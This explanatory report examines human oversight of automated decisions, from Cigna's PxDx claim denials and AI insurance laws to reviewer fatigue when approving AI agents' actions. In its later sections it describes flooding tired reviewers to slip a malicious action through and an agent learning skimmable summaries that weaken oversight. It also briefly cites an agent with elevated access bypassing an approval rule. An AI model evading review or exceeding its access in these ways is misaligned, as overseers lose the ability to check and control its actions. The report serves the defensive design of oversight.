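A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the stipulation, the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses and document searches. Either could finally produce reliable evidence of how long the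 doctors spent and what they saw.

### Laws that ask for a doctor's own judgement

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already required a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make denials on medical grounds. The dispute is about what that person has to do. A newer law, in force since January 2025, keeps the requirement and also requires AI, algorithms and other tools to take account of the patient's own history and be open to inspection, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

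Other states have followed. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026 and six that already had them. The table shows how much the laws' requirements vary. It draws on the text of the Arizona and Colorado laws and on two summaries, Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) and PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

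| State | What the law requires | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | A licensed clinician makes the denial after evaluating the patient's history and circumstances | 11 June 2026 |
| Arizona | A medical director reviews each denial individually and uses independent medical judgement | 1 July 2026 |
| Iowa | AI is not the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds | 1 July 2026 |
| Alabama | AI does not make the decision alone, and the insurer discloses its use | 1 October 2026 |
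| Colorado | A competent clinician reviews and approves any denial on medical grounds that rests on AI output | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | The decision does not rest solely on AI or other software | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement, and the insurer publishes its denial statistics | 1 January 2027 |

A rule that AI must not be the "sole basis" for a denial is the easiest to satisfy on paper, because an insurer could argue that any click by a doctor makes the decision partly human. The Arizona Legislature left much less room for that argument by requiring that the medical director "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could not plausibly claim to have reviewed each one individually.

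Arizona's rule also avoids a dispute about definitions, because it applies wherever the recommendation comes from. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. Under a law that covers only AI, an insurer could similarly argue that a simple list of codes is not AI.

Some states also require insurers to provide information that outsiders could use to check the review. Colorado's insurers must describe their human oversight process and how they keep audit records, according to the Colorado General Assembly. In Iowa, the doctor who requested the treatment receives a written statement of the reviewer's qualifications, according to the National Law Review. That statement would reveal an unqualified reviewer, but Cigna's doctors could all have been well qualified and still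 not have read the files.

Federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, is similar. Holland & Knight (2026) report that insurers may use AI to help decide whether to authorise treatment in advance, but the tools must account for the individual patient's condition.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used to choose job applicants or assess credit. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

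- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the builder's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

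Together, the two articles cover most of the ways a reviewer can fail to judge a request. A recruiter who thinks the software has wrongly rejected an applicant would need to know the software's limits, have a way to reverse the rejection, and be free to do so without the manager's disapproval. The weakest item is awareness of automation bias, because telling people about a bias doesn't necessarily cure it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of security problems with agents approved more actions without close review.

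Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but a company could respond that it had provided training and an override button. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check may add little if the reviewer sees the first one's answer and trusts it, as the nurse in the Septra overdose trusted earlier approvals.

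These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies. The 2027 date covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

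A European version of PxDx might not be subject to any of these duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for health and life insurance, but not private insurers' handling of claims. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, and a hand-made list of procedures and diagnoses may fall into that category.

### When a person only follows the score

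Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

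A company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result, but only if the employee's involvement is meaningful, according to guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without influencing it does not count as meaningful involvement.

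In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying a loan, and a lender that had refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The ruling closed another gap, because otherwise neither company might have to explain the result. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

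The SCHUFA judgment depends on how much influence the score has in practice, so adding a signature doesn't remove the problem. But the court gave no percentage or test for "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It is less clear whether a lender that follows the score 70% of the time also draws strongly on it. The rate of agreement alone can't show this, because a careful loan officer may examine each application and still agree with an accurate score.

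If a 1.2-second sign-off is not meaningful human involvement, a health insurer's denial counts as an automated decision, provided it affects the patient significantly enough. Diagnosis codes are health data, and Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The insurer would therefore need to change its process or find a different legal basis, even if every denial was correct.

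### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people for tasks that research suggests people do badly. Reviewers often defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and misjudge an algorithm's accuracy. His evidence includes experiments he ran with Yiling Chen in which people struggled to tell when a risk prediction was reliable.

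He also argues that such a rule, if it fails to prevent errors, may make it easier to introduce a system that should have been rejected. An agency can use a flawed or controversial algorithm and reassure critics that a person makes the final decision. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person. Cigna defends itself in a similar way, citing its doctors' sign-off to argue that a medical director made each decision.

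Green wants the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. This would move the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the agency. He does not conclude that software should decide alone.

People can catch errors under the right conditions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made a tool show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them some basis for doubting the score. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors had little more than the codes to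 go on.

Another reply is that oversight can be designed to allow for reviewers who sometimes fail. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* proposes measures such as group decisions, limited terms for overseers, and review by courts. These measures respond to Green's doubts about individuals, but they cost more than having one person sign off. An insurer that built PxDx to avoid the cost of reviewing small claims is unlikely to adopt them voluntarily.

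A human signature may also have value even if the signer catches few errors, because the patient knows whom to question and a court can ask that person what they did. But this works only if the signer could realistically have decided differently. Blaming a doctor who had to sign 121,000 denials in two months would punish the person with the least control over the process.

Green's objection is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. It is weaker against Arizona's law and Article 26, which address the quality of the review, but those rules still depend on qualified people with authority noticing mistakes. His demand for evidence seems right for both kinds of rule. It should also apply to the alternatives, since doctors who review claims without software make mistakes too.

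### Evidence a regulator could demand

Time per decision is the easiest evidence to collect, because the software can record when a reviewer opens and signs each case. The regulator should ask for the full range of times and not just the average, since an average of 1.2 seconds could mean that a doctor signs 98 claims in 0.2 seconds each and spends 50 seconds on each of the other two. The records should also show whether the reviewer opened the patient's file. Very short times can prove that no review took place, but long times are weak evidence of a review because a reviewer can leave a case on the screen without reading it, which a required minimum time would encourage.

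Reversal rates measure how often a later reviewer disagrees with the original decision. ProPublica later reported a congressional committee's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures don't cover PxDx, but they show why appeals alone are a poor measure. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 denials and won 80% of the time, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total. If the other 285,000 were wrong just as often, 228,000 more patients would have paid bills that Cigna owed. The true number could be far lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

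To estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points, the regulator could pick 400 denials at random and have independent doctors review the full files without seeing the original decision. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 133 hours, somewhat longer than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials. Approvals need the same check where a wrong one can do harm, as with a loan that the borrower can't repay.

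A random sample measures the errors of the whole process, but it doesn't show whether the human step prevented any. To find out, the company could record the software's recommendation and the reviewer's decision separately, then compare both with the independent doctors' answers. If the software wrongly recommends denial in 40 of the 400 cases and the reviewers correct two of them, they catch 5% of its mistakes. When real mistakes are rare, the company can plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

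Existing rules provide only some of this evidence. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association, and Utah will require public statistics on denials. Neither disclosure shows whether reviewers caught any mistakes. The AI Act's logs could help from December 2027, but only if they record the reviewer's actions as well as the system's outputs. If the evidence then showed that reviewers corrected almost none of the software's mistakes, a regulator could require smaller caseloads and more complete files, then repeat the test. Until the results improved, the regulator should judge the system as if no human reviewed its decisions.

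## How many requests a reviewer can handle

A regulator that orders smaller caseloads has to decide how many cases one person can judge properly. The same question arises for people who review requests from AI agents, and little data exists to answer it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studies the question with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy falls as requests accumulate.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

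Turan labeled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions nobody should allow. Many were deliberately difficult, such as a deletion command disguised by encoding, or one that looks alarming but removes only files the developer can easily download again. Software that Turan calls a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. The guard lets an action run if its score is below a threshold and sends everything else to the reviewer.

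To choose the threshold, Turan assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake: 1 point for asking about a safe action, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through a catastrophic action that nobody should allow. With these penalties, if an action is either safe or catastrophic, a 2% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify asking. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the total penalty was lowest when the guard asked about almost everything, because it could not catch every dangerous action without also flagging nearly every safe one.

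Turan then let the reviewer tire:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

A reviewer's capacity is the number of requests they can judge perfectly. Beyond that number, their chance of catching a dangerous action falls, but never below 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the chance is 100% up to the 25th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

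| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything is worse because each request about a safe action leaves the reviewer with less attention for later requests about dangerous ones. But asking less helps only if the guard is reasonably good at choosing which requests to drop. Dropping them at random would never help in this model, since even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, and no one would catch those the guard let through without asking.

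Turan simulated the reviewers and did not fit the formula to data from real people. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't be evidence that they do. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, even after a break, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, a far larger share than a developer would normally see.

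Which actions count as dangerous is also debatable. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers: a cautious one, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. Their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. A company therefore has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can judge whether its guard makes too many requests.

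### Two policies compared

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous. Policy A asks a reviewer about 40 actions, including 9 of the dangerous ones, while Policy B asks about all 200. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through each queue, and the reviewer follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 25. These numbers are all invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
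| Requests to the reviewer | 40 | 200 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 9 | 10 |
| Average chance of catching each one | 94% | 38% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 8.5 | 3.8 |

Policy A leaves one of the ten dangerous actions unreviewed, but its reviewer is still alert for the other nine. Policy B's reviewer handles 136 of the 200 requests at the lowest accuracy level.

Either of two changes would reverse the result. If Policy A chose its 40 requests at random, they would include only about two dangerous actions, and the reviewer would catch 1.9 of them. If fatigue never pushed the reviewer's accuracy below 90%, Policy B would catch 9.1 dangerous actions and Policy A 8.7. Before a company reduces its requests based on this model, it needs to measure how well its guard selects them and how far its reviewers' accuracy falls.

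An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When the guard sends only 26%, the attack always fails until there are about 100 routine actions, but by 250 it succeeds about 80% of the time. These results assume that the malicious action scores high enough to reach the reviewer.

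Asking less often only delays such an attack, so a firm limit would be safer. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system would slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. An attacker who flooded the queue could still stop work, but would find it harder to get a malicious action approved.

### Tiers of approval

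Agent platforms already save some of reviewers' attention by treating actions differently according to risk. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmations, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person confirm a proposed action or take control and change its details first. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers specify for each tool whether a reviewer can approve, edit or reject its use.

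Such tiers don't limit the total number of requests. If every outgoing email needs confirmation and an agent writes 80 a day, the user still gets 80 prompts. A platform could combine tiers with a daily limit on prompts and hold any emails over the limit as drafts.

### When the danger is rare

People are also more likely to miss dangerous items when those items are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find target objects in images somewhat like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing learn to give up sooner.

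Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff tested another explanation, that people often see the target but answer too quickly. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
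| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people who could correct their answers at first missed 27% of the rarest tools, then corrected well over half of those misses. They had noticed the tool but answered "absent" out of habit.

Designers of approval prompts could apply this finding by having the harness wait ten seconds after an approval before running an irreversible command, so that a developer who clicked by reflex could still cancel it. The delay wouldn't help anyone who had not read the command. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to approving commands, because the volunteers were searching pictures and took less than three seconds on average to answer.

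Fleck and Mitroff doubted that quick answers explained missed tumours, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 scans in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in that session, where half the scans showed cancer. The session differed from normal work in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

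People can miss a rare kind of target even when targets in general are not rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer who often refuses risky deletions might similarly overlook the first command that sends a password to a stranger.

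The low-prevalence effect is another reason to ask less often, provided the guard chooses its requests well. In the example above, nearly a quarter of Policy A's requests are dangerous, compared with a twentieth of Policy B's. Policy A's reviewer would therefore have less work and more reason to look carefully at each request.

### Fake threats in real luggage

Many airports deliberately make screeners see threats more often by inserting stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. When a screener finds one, the machine shows that it was a test. The airport also records each screener's score. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners who score too low and may let them resume work only after they pass a test.

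In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. That score may overstate how well they detect real threats, because some of the fakes were easy to recognise as fakes, and a screener could learn to look for badly inserted pictures instead of weapons. 51 screeners examined 600 of the images and judged that about a third had a visual flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags.

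High scores on planted images also don't guarantee that screeners find real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among baggage screeners as high as 95%. That figure and the 88% come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much the planted images overstate performance. They are still a good reason to run other kinds of tests too.

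There is some laboratory evidence that planted targets improve attention as well as measure it. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was showing them bursts of images in which targets were common and telling them whether they had answered correctly. The bursts also led to more false alarms.

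In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered the planted targets among the ordinary images. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary images contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 planted ones to 250 ordinary images, and false alarms remained rare. Further experiments suggested that the improvement came mainly from making the target seem more common, and that the planted targets had to closely resemble the real ones. Testing reviewers only with fake deletions therefore probably won't make them better at spotting stolen passwords.

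Planted cases may not be better than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not increase the share of cancers detected compared with having two people screen each case. A second, independent reviewer costs more but can catch a cancer that the first missed, whereas planted cases can only make the first reviewer more alert.

### Planted requests for an AI agent

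A company could use planted requests to test an agent's whole escalation channel. A heartbeat can show that messages get through, but not that anyone judges them well. The test has to begin with an action the agent appears to propose, because putting a dangerous prompt directly on the reviewer's screen skips the trigger and the delivery. The test harness also has to replace the action with a harmless stand-in so that a wrong approval does no damage. To check whether the agent obeys a refusal, the company can run some tests on an isolated copy of the system.

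The results could show which link fails most often, as in this invented example with 200 planted requests:

| Stage | Requests that got this far |
|---|---|
| The trigger fired | 190 |
| The request reached the reviewer's screen | 185 |
| The reviewer opened it | 160 |
| The reviewer refused it | 90 |
| The refusal arrived in time | 85 |
| The agent obeyed | 84 |

This channel works 42% of the time. Better delivery could save at most five more requests, while better judgement could save up to 70, so the company should start with what reviewers see and how much time they have.

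Reid and colleagues suggest including replays of real near misses. The company gives someone enough time and resources to work out the right answer to a past case, then compares that answer with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. The difference shows how many known problems reviewers miss because they are busy.

Such tests take little working time, but they produce results slowly. Adding one planted request to the 50 real ones a reviewer gets each day raises the workload by 2%. After 100 days, the company would know that reviewer's success rate only to within about 10 percentage points. With a team of ten, it could measure the team's average just as precisely in ten days.

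The bigger problem may be that reviewers stop believing dangerous requests are real. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, and one test request is planted for every 50 real ones. Then about 20 of every 21 dangerous requests are tests. A reviewer who assumes a dangerous request is a test will still correctly refuse it, but one who assumes an alarm is a test may do nothing while a real emergency develops.

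Reviewers may also resent being tricked, so the company should tell them in advance that it runs tests, and reveal each test as soon as they answer it. It should also plant harmless requests or check how many ordinary ones reviewers refuse, because otherwise the easiest way to get a perfect score is to refuse everything.

### Proposals to protect reviewers' attention

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents gradually weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. It collects countermeasures from research on automation and proposes some new ones. It is a position paper and does not test these proposals experimentally.

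| Proposal | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Limit each reviewer's load | Turan simulated the effect of asking less often, without real reviewers |
| Plant known errors | Airports use planted threats routinely, and Becker and colleagues found a benefit in the laboratory |
| Track review times and refusals | Ancker and colleagues used similar records to study clinicians, but did not test a remedy |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information | New and untested |
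| Check whether an agent's writing style changes as reviewers tire | New and untested |
| Require breaks and rotate reviewers | Researchers have studied related methods for people who monitor automation, but Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Have reviewers practise the work without AI | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |
| Separate reviewers from people who gain by approval | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial with agents |

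Monitoring takes little extra work because the software can record most of the data, but the records are ambiguous. A reviewer who speeds up may have stopped reading or may have learned the job. Planted requests can help distinguish the two. If the faster reviewer still catches as many of them, there is little cause for concern. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff performance. They also warn that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target, which could easily happen with review times.

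The check on writing style is meant to catch an unintended effect of training an agent on people's approvals. If tired reviewers accept confident, easily skimmed summaries, the agent may learn to write more of them, which would make it harder to oversee. Comparing its summaries with the raw record of its actions would be a more direct test, because a change in style is harmless if the summaries remain accurate.

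Breaks probably reduce fatigue but are unlikely to stop reviewers from missing rare targets. The volunteers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could rest after every 200 images, and those without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools. Each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing, so it is best to rotate reviewers between tasks or to allow time for a handover.

Reid and colleagues suggest preserving people's skills by setting aside some decisions for them to make without the agent. This also produces examples that the company can compare with the agent's decisions. If a task takes an hour by hand and 10 minutes with an agent, doing one task in ten by hand raises the average from 10 minutes to 15. The extra time may be worthwhile for a hospital that needs doctors who can work without the software, but less so for a business that could wait for a repair.

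Separating reviewers from those who benefit is hardest in everyday coding, where the developer who approves a command also wants the job finished. Cigna's medical directors had a related conflict because their employer saved money when they signed denials. A separate reviewer would have less reason to hurry, but would also know less about the project and cost more. A reasonable compromise is to require a second person only for irreversible actions on live systems. The harness has to enforce that rule, or an agent with elevated access could avoid it, as Amazon's Kiro did.
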